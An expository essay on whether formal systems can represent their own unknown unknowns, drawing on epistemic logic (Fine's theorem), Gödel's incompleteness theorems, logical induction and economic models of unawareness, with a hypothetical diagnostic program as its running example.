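# Unknown unknowns in formal systems: can a system represent the gaps in its own model of ignorance?

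## Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and what a formal model leaves out

A known unknown is a question that a person or system can state and treats as unanswered. An unknown unknown is a gap that the person or system does not treat as a gap. This distinction is harder to apply to formal systems than to people. A formal system here means anything that works out its answers by fixed rules from an explicit stock of symbols or numbers, such as a logical theory, a database, a probability model or a trained classifier. Such a system can record that it lacks the answer to a question. It is much less obvious whether it can also record that its stock of questions is too small, and anyone who claims that a piece of software "knows its limits" is claiming that it can do something like this.

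A diagnostic program might have a fixed list of 40 diseases. A doctor enters a patient's symptoms and test results, and the program gives each disease a probability, with the 40 probabilities adding up to 1. For a child with a fever and a rash, it gives measles 0.55 and scarlet fever 0.30, and divides the remaining 0.15 among the other 38 diseases. The question of which of the 40 diseases the child has is a known unknown, because the program can represent it, the spread of probabilities shows that it is still open, and a further test could settle it.

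### Three gaps that share a name

Suppose the program also applies a large set of medical rules, which may or may not be enough to exclude tuberculosis for one patient. Finding out requires a long search through chains of rules, and the search has not finished. The program has not yet determined whether the patient has tuberculosis or whether the file already settles the question. If the file leaves the question open, there is a gap that the program does not mark as a gap, even though its vocabulary contains every word needed to describe it. This is second-order ignorance, which means not knowing whether one is ignorant about a given question.

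Another patient has a disease that is not on the list, perhaps because doctors first described it after the programmers had finished. The program has no symbol for this disease, so it cannot represent the possibility that the patient has it, and it divides a total probability of 1 among 40 wrong answers.

A third patient has malaria, which is on the list. Every malaria patient in the programmers' records had recently been to the tropics, so the program in effect treats such travel as necessary for having the disease. This patient has never travelled, but she lives beside an airport, and the mosquito that bit her came in on a plane. The program assigns influenza a probability of 0.98. It could represent malaria and the question of whether she had it, but the false assumption about travel led to a confident error.

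| The gap | In the diagnostic program | Field, and its usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order ignorance about a question the system can state | The program has not worked out whether the file settles the tuberculosis question | Epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge): "second-order ignorance", "Rumsfeld ignorance" |
| Missing concept | The patient's disease is not among the 40 | Economics: "unawareness", "unforeseen contingency" |
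| Confident error from a false assumption | Influenza gets 0.98 and the patient has malaria | Machine learning: "unknown unknown" |

In machine learning, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, define known unknowns as cases where a model errs with low confidence, and unknown unknowns as cases where it errs with high confidence. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Because colour alone separates the two groups, the classifier may rely on it, and would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Their method for finding such errors assumes that the recorded features (nose shape, whiskers and so on) are rich enough to characterise the blind spots. If the features are too poor, they say, no learning algorithm would do better than blind search.

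Other papers use the phrase only for that excluded case. In *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020), the data lack a feature, so the learner needs new features rather than more labels. The diagnostic program would be in this position if its inputs left out contact with birds and it therefore could not tell psittacosis, a pneumonia that people catch from parrots, from other pneumonias. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the phrase for examples from outside the closed world in which a model was trained. So within one field, "unknown unknown" can mean either a confident error or a missing concept.

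The two can also coincide in a single patient. A new disease may resemble nothing on the list and leave the 40 scores nearly equal. The program's output then indicates uncertainty, but only about which of the 40 diseases the patient has. A new virus that looks like influenza, however, will probably get a high score for influenza. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes the same difficulty in open set recognition, where a system sorts inputs into known classes and flags those that belong to none. The system's measure of uncertainty may fail when unknown inputs closely resemble known ones.

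### Where the phrase comes from

In 1955 the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham drew up a two-by-two grid, the Johari window, that sorts facts about a person by whether the person knows them and whether other people do. By 1968 people in American weapons procurement were talking about known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and the aerospace industry came to call the latter "unk-unks". The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld about the lack of evidence that Iraq's government was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld distinguished the things "we know we know", the things we know we do not know, and "the ones we don't know we don't know".

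Rumsfeld's list covers only what one party knows, whereas the Johari window also covers what a second party knows, which is useful here. The airport malaria case belongs in the box that Luft and Ingham labelled "blind", for what others see and the person does not, because a doctor who had met such a case before would spot the error at once. A disease that nobody has yet described belongs in the box for what neither party knows.

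### State spaces, probabilities and knowledge

A formal system in the strict sense consists of a language, axioms (sentences taken as starting points), and inference rules for deriving new sentences from given ones. The language determines what the system can express, and the axioms and rules determine which sentences it can prove.

A state space is the set of all complete situations that a model distinguishes. *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (Modica and Rustichini, 1999) builds its state space from elementary sentences such as "it rains", and each state fixes every sentence as true or false. If the diagnostic program treats every disease as separately present or absent, it has 2<sup>40</sup> states, about 1.1 trillion. If it assumes that each patient has exactly one of the diseases, it has only 40 states. Adding a forty-first disease to the larger space doubles it, because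 every old state splits into one with the new disease and one without. A program that lacks the concept of the new disease treats each of these pairs as a single situation.

A probability distribution gives each state a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Suppose the program has no information about a patient and gives each of the 40 diseases a probability of 1/40, or 0.025. This is the most uncertain distribution possible over the 40 diseases, but it still implies complete certainty that the patient has one of them. Modica and Rustichini make the same criticism of standard decision theory, in which the decision maker may be unsure which state is true but "has no ignorance about the state space".

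Logicians write Kφ for "the subject knows that φ", where φ stands for any sentence. Saying that a program knows φ is shorthand for saying that φ is true and that the program's contents are enough to establish it. Nobody can know a falsehood, so Kφ implies φ. Logicians usually define K using possible worlds. Kφ holds when φ is true in every world that the subject's information does not rule out.

With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", K yields definitions of ignorance. Fan (2025), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, sets out a group of them that the philosopher Kit Fine introduced:

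- A subject is ignorant whether φ when it knows neither φ nor the opposite: Iφ = ¬Kφ ∧ ¬K¬φ.
- It is second-order ignorant when it is ignorant whether it is ignorant: IIφ.
- It is Rumsfeld ignorant when it is ignorant whether φ and does not know that it is: Iφ ∧ ¬KIφ.

Fine (2017) shows in *Ignorance of ignorance* that, under these definitions and quite plausible assumptions, nobody can know of their own second-order ignorance.

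All the gaps in the table fit the formula for Rumsfeld ignorance. In the malaria case, the program does not know that the patient has malaria, and it cannot know that she does not, since that is false. So it is ignorant of whether she has it, and it does not know that it is ignorant, because its own numbers leave almost no doubt. The shared formula probably explains why one phrase came to cover such different problems. But the formula cannot distinguish them, which is a serious defect because the remedies differ. The tuberculosis case needs more computation, the unlisted disease needs a larger vocabulary, and the malaria case needs someone to withdraw an assumption.

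To describe a missing concept, Modica and Rustichini distinguish three conditions. A subject is certain about p when it knows whether p is true. It is consciously uncertain when it does not know p and knows that it does not (¬Kp ∧ K¬Kp). It is unaware when it does not know p, does not know that it does not know, and so on without end; p is not present to its mind, and either p or its opposite would come as a surprise. Their earlier paper, *Unawareness*, formalizes this as a symmetry axiom, under which a subject is aware of p exactly when it is aware of not-p. A missing concept should behave this way, since a program with no symbol for a disease can consider neither its presence nor its absence.

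As Modica and Rustichini state, their definition works only for a subject without false beliefs. It gives the wrong result for the malaria patient. The program does not know the sentence "this patient does not have malaria", because the sentence is false, and it does not know that it does not know it. The formula therefore classifies the program as unaware of the sentence, even though malaria is on its list.

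Confident error therefore needs a separate concept. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) call it disbelieving ignorance, where φ is true but the subject believes it is false. An example is someone who believes that her brother is in Rome when he is not. They note that this kind of ignorance cannot be defined in terms of knowledge alone.

They also show why possible worlds cannot capture a missing concept, with an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England could consider whether England could avoid war with France (p), but not whether it could avoid a *nuclear* war with France (q). The sentence "p, and either q or not q" is true in the same worlds as p, since "q or not q" is true in every world. Any operator that depends only on the worlds where a sentence is true must therefore treat the two sentences alike, even though William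 could grasp only p. A formal model of unawareness must also record which subjects a person or program can think about.

### Models of ignorance, and models of those models

A system's *model of ignorance* is the part that represents what the system does not know. In the diagnostic program, this is the set of 40 numbers, plus any marks the program keeps for unfinished searches. A database might use empty fields, and a classifier might use a confidence score. Each of these is itself a model that covers some set of questions and grades them as more or less open, so a question outside that set gets no grade.

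An obvious repair is to add a second model that describes the failings of the first. The programmers could write a supervisor that lists what may have gone wrong: the patient has an unlisted disease, the patient has two diseases at once, the laboratory swapped two samples, or the thermometer is faulty. The original program could represent none of these possibilities, and now all four are known unknowns with probabilities attached. But these four probabilities and the probability that nothing is wrong add up to 1, which leaves out any other problem, such as an error in the software that copies test results into the file. A third model could describe the failings of the supervisor, but it would need a list as well. However many models the programmers add, the top one has a state space, and none of the models describes what that space omits.

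Modica and Rustichini face a version of this problem when they define a complete description of a subject's knowledge, including what the subject knows about that knowledge. They remark that such a description has to be thought of as available only to an outside theorist. That assumption is reasonable for studying someone else's gaps, but it is less reassuring to someone building a system, because the theorist's description is also a model and the theorist may be missing something too.

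The regress rules out a complete inventory of gaps, one that covers its own omissions. Extra levels may still be useful, since each may turn some gaps into questions that the system can formulate. The regress also does not obviously prevent the system from stating that some list in the stack, possibly the top one, is incomplete. That statement does not name a specific gap, so it does not require a longer list.

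### Specific gaps and general gaps

A *specific gap* is a named item that is missing, such as Lyme disease from the list. A *general gap* is the fact that something unnamed is missing. In logical notation, the specific gap is ¬Listed(Lyme disease) and the general gap is ∃x(Disease(x) ∧ ¬Listed(x)), or "there is a disease that is not listed". Medicine has described new diseases so often that a doctor can have excellent grounds for the general sentence without being able to give an example. A program can write the general sentence if it has the words "disease" and "listed", but the sentence is false if the program's variables range only over the 40 diseases on the list.

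In *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, the psychologist Michael Smithson gives a reason for thinking that specific gaps are the harder kind to represent from the inside. He asks who is attributing the ignorance to whom. One person can sensibly claim that someone else does not know that they do not know X, but nobody can sensibly make that claim about themselves in the present tense. If the speaker holds a false conviction, the claim amounts to "I believe this, and it is false", which no one can believe in the ordinary sense. If X has never occurred to the speaker, the speaker cannot mention it.

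The argument seems right, but it applies only to a named X. People can say "some of my beliefs are false" or "there are things I have never thought of" without contradicting themselves, and neither sentence names a particular X. Naming a gap also changes its status for a program. Once the programmers store the sentence about Lyme disease in a form the program can use, the gap is a known unknown, even if the program still can't diagnose the disease.

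The name for something a model leaves out usually has to come from outside the model. Smithson recommends spending time with people whose knowledge differs from one's own. For classifiers, Lakkaraju and colleagues rely on an oracle, an outside source that supplies the true label for a limited number of cases. Neither method can identify a disease that no one has described.

This leaves open whether a formal system can represent its own specific gaps, or the general one, and what use the representation would be. A clinic that learns that Lyme disease is missing from its list of diagnoses can order a test for it. The general statement that some disease is missing is much less useful, because it is equally true for every patient and so gives no more reason to doubt one diagnosis than another. To change what the clinic does, it would have to come with an estimate of how many patients have an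 unlisted disease, or with some sign of which patients they are.

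## Checking what a system can know or prove about its own ignorance

Even if the diagnostic program has a name for every disease that matters, so that each gap in what it knows concerns a question it can state, it may not be able to find all its gaps by checking its questions one at a time. In the case of the tuberculosis patient, the program can note that the question is open only by establishing that nothing in the file settles it, and it may have no way to do that. By Fine's theorem, a subject can never detect this kind of gap in itself, at least on common assumptions about knowledge. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems lead to a stricter limit for systems that establish things by proof.

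### Fine's theorem

Fine works in a system of modal logic called S4, which makes these assumptions about knowledge:

- Whatever a subject knows is true: Kφ → φ. Logicians call this axiom T.
- Whoever knows something knows that they know it: Kφ → KKφ. This is positive introspection, or axiom 4.
- A subject knows every theorem of the logic, and whoever knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ.

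S4 leaves out negative introspection, the principle that whoever does not know something knows that they do not know it.

As before, Ip means that the subject knows neither p nor ¬p. Rumsfeld ignorance is Ip ∧ ¬KIp, and second-order ignorance, IIp, expands to ¬KIp ∧ ¬K¬Ip. Fine argues from these definitions as follows.

1. *Second-order ignorance implies plain ignorance.* Suppose the subject is not ignorant whether p, because it knows p. By positive introspection it knows that it knows p, so it also knows that it is not ignorant whether p. The same holds if it knows ¬p. A subject that is not ignorant therefore always knows that it is not, and so cannot be second-order ignorant.
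2. *Second-order ignorance implies Rumsfeld ignorance.* Step 1 gives Ip. The other half, ¬KIp, is already part of the definition of IIp.
3. *Nobody can know that they are Rumsfeld ignorant.* Suppose a subject knows Ip ∧ ¬KIp. Then it knows the first half, which gives KIp. But whatever it knows is true, so the second half is true as well, which gives ¬KIp. This is a contradiction.
4. *Nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant.* A subject that knew IIp could infer by step 2 that it was Rumsfeld ignorant, and step 3 rules that out.

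A second-order ignorant subject cannot know that it is second-order ignorant. It also cannot know that it is not, because that is false and only truths can be known. It is therefore third-order ignorant too, and the same argument shows that it is ignorant at every higher order.

A model with two possible worlds illustrates this. Let p be "this patient has tuberculosis". In world v, p is true and the file contains a positive culture (bacteria grown from her sputum). In world w, p is false and the file contains no such culture. If the actual world is v, the culture rules out w, leaving only v. If the actual world is w, nothing rules out v, because the program has no record that its file is complete. In the usual terms, w "sees" both w and v, while v "sees" only v.

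| | In w | In v |
|---|---|---|
| p: she has tuberculosis | false | true |
| Ip: the program is ignorant whether p | true | false |
| IIp: it is ignorant whether it is ignorant | true | false |
| K(IIp): it knows that it is second-order ignorant | false | false |

In w, the program is ignorant whether p because it sees one world where p is true and one where p is false. It is also second-order ignorant, because it sees one world where it is ignorant whether p and one where it is not. But it does not know that it is second-order ignorant, because it would have to be so in every world it sees, and it is not in v.

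Fine considers a natural way round the result, in which the program prints a list of everything it knows. In w the list contains neither p nor ¬p, so anyone who reads it and knows it is complete can conclude that the program is ignorant of whether p. But the program can draw this conclusion only if it too knows that the list is complete. In v it would know p as well as everything on the list, so the same list would be incomplete. Since the program in w cannot rule out v, it cannot know that the list is complete. It would need the further information that the file is closed, and adding such information to a database has drawbacks of its own.

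Fine shows that a subject cannot know even the weaker claim that it is second-order ignorant about *at least one* of the questions p₁, …, pₙ. If the subject knew this claim, the claim would be true in every world accessible from its own. If it is second-order ignorant about p₁, then in one of those worlds it has settled p₁, and by positive introspection p₁ stays settled in every world accessible from there. Since the claim is still true in that world, the subject must be second-order ignorant there about another question. Repeating the argument leads to a world where every question is settled but the claim is still true, which is a contradiction.

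This argument requires a finite list of questions. An example with an infinite list uses an endless series of worlds 0, 1, 2, …, each of which has access to itself and all later worlds. The sentence pₘ is false before world m and true from world m onwards. In world k, the subject is second-order ignorant about every pₘ with m greater than k. Such an m always exists, so in every world the subject knows that it is second-order ignorant about some pₘ, although it cannot know this of any particular one. The example satisfies all the axioms of S4, but it is of little use for a program with a finite list of questions, such as one about 40 diseases.

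### How much depends on the axioms

Fine's theorem depends on assumptions that are often left out when it is quoted. Dropping positive introspection leaves the system T, in which step 1 fails. Suppose the subject cannot rule out x or y when it is in world x, y or z when it is in y, and only z when it is in z. Let p be true in x and y and false in z. In x the subject knows p but does not know that it knows p, because it cannot rule out y, where it is ignorant whether p. So it is second-order ignorant in x. It is also second-order ignorant in y, because there it is ignorant whether p but cannot rule out z, where it knows that p is false. The subject in x is therefore second-order ignorant in every world it cannot rule out, so it knows that it is second-order ignorant. Fine proves that in T any combination of ignorance and its absence across the orders is consistent, and that ignorance of every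 order is knowable. Rumsfeld ignorance is still unknowable in T, because step 3 does not use positive introspection.

Adding negative introspection to S4 gives S5, in which second-order ignorance is impossible. A subject that knows neither p nor ¬p then knows that it knows neither, so it knows that it is ignorant.

| Assumptions about knowledge | What can be true of a subject and a question |
|---|---|
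| T: what it knows is true | Any pattern of ignorance across the orders |
| S4: T with positive introspection | No ignorance; ignorance that the subject knows of; or ignorance at every order |
| S5: S4 with negative introspection | No ignorance, or ignorance that the subject knows of |
| S4M: S4 with the assumption that the subject can never rule out that it has settled the question | No ignorance, or ignorance at every order |

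Someone building a system needs to work out which row describes it. Positive introspection is easy, since a program can log each conclusion as it draws it. Negative introspection requires the program to establish that it has failed to find an answer, which it can do only if its search ends and it can confirm that the search covered everything relevant. A program may manage this for some questions and not for others.

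In *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*, Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023) consider negative introspection too demanding as a general rule and look for weaker conditions under which a subject knows that it is ignorant about a particular proposition p. They add an operator for belief and assume that a subject's beliefs are consistent and that it believes whatever it knows. One sufficient condition is that the subject knows that it believes neither p nor ¬p. It then knows that it knows neither, since knowing either would involve believing it.

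Their treatment of false belief applies to the malaria patient from the airport. Let φ be "this patient does not have malaria", which the program believes and which is false. Suppose that whenever the program believes something, it also believes that it *knows* it. Then it believes that it knows φ, so it does not believe, and therefore does not know, that it does not know φ. Its ignorance is second-order, and Fine's theorem applies. Aldini and his coauthors show that second-order ignorance does not arise if the program instead knows that it believes φ and knows that it does not know φ. This second case corresponds to a design that stores "no malaria" as a working conclusion, marked as falling short of knowledge. The mark does not correct the error, but it keeps the question open and so gives the program a reason to order a blood test.

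### Establishing ignorance from outside

*We don't know we don't know* (Carrara, Chiffi and colleagues, 2019) replies to Fine that a person can justifiably assert second-order ignorance even if nobody can know it. In the paper's logic, an assertion is justified when a proof of its content exists, and proof and knowledge are separate notions. The only link between them is that if a claim has a proof, nobody can know that the claim is false. A proof that the program is second-order ignorant whether p is therefore consistent with the program being unable to know it.

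The two-world model shows how this is possible. Suppose that in world w, proof rules out v but the program's own knowledge does not. Anyone who has that proof need only consider w, where the program is second-order ignorant, so they are justified in asserting that it is. But they have information the program lacks, for example because they have read the whole file. *We Don’t Know We Don’t Know* states that its asserter is an idealised subject, distinct from the ignorant one, and that identifying the two would be "a puzzling situation". The reply therefore shows that statements about a subject's second-order ignorance can be meaningful and well supported. It does not give the subject a way to support such statements about itself, so to that extent Fine's result stands.

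Jie Fan's work on Rumsfeld ignorance bears on the same point, though it starts from a question about language. One might think that a system needs a symbol for knowledge before it can even formulate Rumsfeld ignorance. Fan shows, in a result credited to Yanjing Wang, that a symbol for plain ignorance is enough. Whatever axioms knowledge satisfies, a subject is Rumsfeld ignorant of φ exactly when

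Iφ ∧ (IIφ ∨ I(φ → Iφ)).

To see why, suppose that the subject is ignorant whether φ and sees a world in which it is not ignorant whether φ. If it also sees a world in which it is ignorant whether φ, it is second-order ignorant, and the first alternative holds. Otherwise, it is not ignorant whether φ in any world it sees, so among those worlds "φ → Iφ" is true exactly where φ is false. Since the subject sees both worlds where φ is true and worlds where φ is false, it is ignorant whether φ → Iφ. A system that can mark questions as open, and can apply the mark to sentences that already contain it, can therefore write a formula expressing its own Rumsfeld ignorance, but by step 3 it can't know that the formula is true.

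Fan then uses two kinds of knowledge, one to define "ignorant whether" and one to judge that ignorance, where the second rules out no more worlds than the first. One can read this as a program and a monitor that has no information beyond what the program has. Under the S4 axioms, the monitor cannot know that the program is second-order ignorant. Rumsfeld ignorance no longer implies second-order ignorance in this setting, but it also remains unknowable. A supervisor that only re-examines a program's own information therefore can't detect this sort of gap any better than the program can. It needs something more, such as the complete file or a guarantee that the file is complete.

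### What a theory of arithmetic can prove about itself

Knowledge in Fine's sense is an idealisation, but for a theory of arithmetic it has an exact counterpart: what the theory proves. Let T be a theory such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and suppose a computer can check whether any sequence of sentences is a proof in T. If we give each sentence and each proof a code number, statements about proofs become statements about numbers, which T can express. Let □A be the arithmetical sentence "some number is the code of a proof of A in T". T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so we can express its consistency as the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), called Con(T).

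The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derive what follows from three properties of □:

- P1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: T proves □A → □□A.

P3 corresponds to positive introspection. Gödel also showed how to construct a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. People often read G as "I am not provable", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns that the construction guarantees only that G and ¬□G have the same truth value.

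If T is consistent, it does not prove G. If it did, then by P1 it would prove □G, and by the equivalence it would also prove ¬□G. This is half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and T can carry out the argument itself. Each of the following is provable in T:

1. G → (□G → 0 = 1), from the equivalence.
2. □G → □(□G → 0 = 1), from line 1 by P1 and P2.
3. □G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)), from line 2 by P2.
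4. □G → □(0 = 1), from line 3 and P3.
5. Con(T) → ¬□G, from line 4 by reversing the implication.

So T itself proves a statement about a specific gap, namely that if T is consistent, it does not prove G. If T is consistent, it cannot also prove Con(T), because it would then prove ¬□G by line 5 and G by the equivalence, and a consistent T does not prove G. Hence a consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

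A short argument extends this to every sentence. A contradiction implies anything, so T proves 0 = 1 → A for any A. By P1 and P2, T also proves □(0 = 1) → □A, and therefore ¬□A → Con(T). If T proved ¬□A for even one sentence A, it would prove its own consistency. **A consistent theory of this kind therefore never proves that a sentence is unprovable in that theory**, even when the sentence is "2 + 2 = 5".

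T can still prove a good deal about failed searches. A computer can check whether a given number codes a proof of A, so if A has no proof, T proves of each number separately that it does not code one. T can then prove that there is no proof among the first billion candidates, but it never proves that there is none at all. A program working on the tuberculosis question could likewise record "no derivation found within ten million steps", which would be true and useful, though weaker than "the file leaves the question open".

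Negative introspection therefore fails completely for proof. If T proved ¬□A → □¬□A for every A, it would prove Con(T) → □Con(T). But T also proves □Con(T) → □(0 = 1), which is the second incompleteness theorem formalized in T. T would therefore prove that if it is consistent then it is inconsistent, and hence that it is inconsistent.

Suppose T proves no false sentence of the form "there is a proof of such-and-such" and decides neither A nor ¬A. T does not prove that it leaves A undecided, since this would include a proof of ¬□A. It also does not prove that it decides A, since that would be a false sentence of the kind just excluded. So whenever such a theory is ignorant about a sentence, in the sense that it proves neither the sentence nor its negation, it is also ignorant about whether it is ignorant, and the same holds at every higher order. This is the pattern in the last row of Fine's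 table, but provability does not satisfy all the axioms behind that table. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves A, then A" only for those A that it already proves. Fine notes that his theorem needs only consistency, not truth, and so has a version for provability.

The condition about false sentences matters as well, because consistency alone does not make a theory's account of itself accurate. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent", because Peano Arithmetic cannot refute that axiom. Yet the new theory proves its own inconsistency, so for every sentence A it proves □A, which states that A is provable in the theory. Its model of ignorance is therefore empty.

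A theorem by Gregory Chaitin separates the specific from the general gap more sharply than G does. Call the length of the shortest program that prints a string of bits the *complexity* of the string. There are only finitely many programs of length up to any number L, so T can prove that some string on a long enough finite list has complexity above L. Chaitin showed that for a suitable L, a consistent T cannot prove this of any particular string. Otherwise, a program shorter than L could search T's proofs for one that a particular string has complexity above L, then print that string, so the string's complexity would be below L. The lecture notes give an estimate of well under 10,000 for L, using Python programs and ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their work.

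### Moving the gap up a level

Adding the missing statement, Con(T), to T as an axiom gives a theory T₁ that proves that T does not prove G, and also that T does not prove 2 + 2 = 5. But T₁ is another theory of the same kind, so it does not prove Con(T₁), and it proves of no sentence that T₁ itself cannot prove it. Adding Con(T₁) gives T₂, and so on. One can also combine these infinitely many theories into one, add its consistency statement, and continue. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* follows the sequence up to the point where arithmetic can no longer describe the combined theory.

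Alan Turing studied such sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He found that if all numbers have property F, and a computer can check F for each number, then the sentence "all numbers have property F" becomes provable soon after the first infinite level. In *Transfinite Recursive Progressions of Axiomatic Theories* (1962), Solomon Feferman replaced the consistency statement with a stronger principle, roughly that if T proves F for each individual number, then all numbers have F. He showed that some sequence of theories built this way proves every true sentence of arithmetic.

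This does not escape incompleteness, because an infinite level has many possible descriptions, and the resulting theory depends on which one is used. In his proof, Turing builds the description from the sentence to be proved, and recognising that description as legitimate amounts to knowing that the sentence is true. No algorithm can identify the legitimate descriptions in general. The hierarchy therefore replaces the question of what T cannot prove with the question of which levels to trust, which someone has to answer from outside the hierarchy. The same problem arises at the first step, since anyone who doubts that T is consistent will hardly be reassured by a proof of its consistency in the stronger theory T₁.

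### From Gödel to "no machine can know its limits"

Concluding from all this that no machine can know its own limits, as people sometimes do, requires several further premises, and for many real systems at least one of them is false.

Gödel's theorems apply to a machine only if it can be treated as a theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose output includes everything that follows from its axioms. The diagnostic program does not meet this condition. If its rules only combine statements about which of 40 diseases are present, it has 2<sup>40</sup> states, and a computer can in principle check them all to determine whether the file settles the tuberculosis question. If the search finishes without an answer, the program can correctly record that the question is open, and Gödel's theorems do not forbid this. The obstacles are the time the search takes and any doubt about whether the file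 is complete. For machines in general, it may not be clear which theory is at issue, because a computer produces strings of symbols and someone has to decide how to read them as statements.

"Know" also has to mean "prove unconditionally, from its own axioms". A machine that proves "if I am consistent, I do not prove G" has correctly described one of its limits. Engineers accept conditional statements about bridges, and it is unclear why a machine's account of itself should meet a higher standard. The theorem does show that the machine needs some basis other than its own proof for assuming that it is consistent.

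The machine must also represent its own proofs in the ordinary way. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant in which a proof of A counts only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. If T is consistent, the same sentences are provable under both definitions. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, T can prove its "consistency" in Rosser's terms. T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code number k, and it can check that no number up to k codes a proof of 0 = 1. By definition, any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code number doesn't count, so the result doesn't rule out an ordinary proof of 0 = 1. When someone claims that a system has verified its own soundness, it helps to know what the claim counts as a proof. An inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency, since it proves everything.

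Finally, "limits" has to mean what the machine cannot prove, or whether it is correct, since it may be able to know other facts about itself. Aldini and his coauthors report a 2014 result by Samuel Alexander that a machine can know its own code exactly but cannot also know that it is correct, even if it is. They add that, in at least one case, researchers have defined a machine that knows both. A machine can therefore have a complete description of its own mechanism without a guarantee about what that mechanism will output. The general slogan does not distinguish between these two kinds of self-knowledge.

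Given all these premises, a consistent machine of this kind cannot prove any unconditional statement of the form "I cannot prove A". This does limit theorem provers that work in arithmetic or set theory, but the limit is much narrower than the slogan suggests.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

The result is severe largely because it treats proof as all or nothing. T either proves ¬□A or does not, and the lack of a proof does not distinguish a sentence A that is almost certainly unprovable from one that will be proved in T tomorrow. A reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences can express this difference. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four coauthors, describes an algorithm that assigns every sentence a probability each day, while a theorem prover for a theory such as Peano Arithmetic slowly lists what it has proved.

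"Logical Induction" judges the probabilities an algorithm assigns to sentences by imagining a market. The probability of a sentence is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling tickets that can be computed in a reasonable amount of time. The algorithm meets the paper's criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader could make such profits by exploiting a pattern that the prices persistently ignored, so the prices must eventually reflect every pattern that an efficient strategy can detect.

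Garrabrant and his coauthors prove that the probability their reasoner gives each sentence converges to a limit, and that this limit lies strictly between 0 and 1 if the theory neither proves nor refutes the sentence. If Peano Arithmetic proves no falsehoods, its consistency statement is such a sentence, and so is "Peano Arithmetic does not prove A" for any A that it does not prove. The reasoner therefore gives each of these sentences a positive probability and never becomes certain of it. It does not know that the gap exists, but it represents the possible gap as an open question with a probability, which makes the gap a known unknown.

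The reasoner does better on bounded questions. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the reasoner assigns on day n to Peano Arithmetic yielding no contradiction within f(n) steps approaches 1 as n increases. The reasoner comes to expect no contradiction on any timescale it can describe, although it never becomes certain that there is none. It also learns to describe its own probabilities accurately. For large n, if it gives a sentence a probability comfortably between 0.3 and 0.4 on day n, the reasoner is almost certain that the probability is in that range.

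Gödel used self-reference to construct an unprovable sentence, but the algorithm can assign a sensible probability to a self-referential sentence. One such sentence is true exactly when the algorithm's probability for it on day n is below 0.5. If the algorithm were certain that the sentence was true or that it was false, it would be wrong, and a trader could profit from the mistake. The algorithm's probability for the sentence approaches 0.5 as n grows.

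These guarantees concern the long run and give no computable bound on how long the reasoner takes to become reliable. On any particular day, it may be badly wrong without any sign of it. The paper presents its algorithm, which is far too slow to use, as a proof that the criterion can be met. The algorithm also takes its language as given, so it assigns no probability to a sentence containing a word that the language lacks.

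## Giving a system the means to say that it may lack a concept

The diagnostic program cannot mark Lyme disease as an open question because, unlike tuberculosis, it is not on the program's list. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) surveys work by economists and computer scientists since the 1980s on formal models of unawareness, in which a subject reasons well with the concepts it has but lacks others.

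In 1998, the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that, under four conditions that all look mild, a single state space cannot represent unawareness. A state space is the obvious place to build a model of unawareness because knowledge is already easy to define there.

### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Let Ω be the state space. An event is a set of states, and ¬E is the set of states outside E. K(E) is the set of states in which the subject knows E, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. Both are events, so K and U can be nested, as in K(U(E)). E ⊆ F means that F holds in every state where E holds.

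| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) | A subject that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E |
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | A subject never knows that it is unaware of E |
| AU reflection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | A subject that is unaware of E is unaware that it is unaware of E |
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | A subject always knows the event that holds in every state |

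Plausibility is half of Modica and Rustichini's definition of unawareness. KU introspection matches Smithson's point that nobody can name a thing and sincerely claim never to have thought of it. AU reflection holds because the thought "I am unaware of Lyme disease" requires the concept of Lyme disease. Necessitation looks the safest of the four. Schipper notes that every notion of knowledge or belief in the literature satisfies it, including probabilistic ones, because a probability distribution always assigns probability 1 to the whole state space.

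The proof takes one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose the program is unaware of E in some state. By AU reflection, it is also unaware that it is unaware of E. By plausibility, applied to U(E), it does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E. But by KU introspection, it never knows that it is unaware of E, so "the program does not know that it is unaware of E" holds in every state and is the event Ω. By necessitation, the program knows Ω, which contradicts the result from plausibility. So U(E) is empty, and since E was arbitrary, the program is aware of every event.

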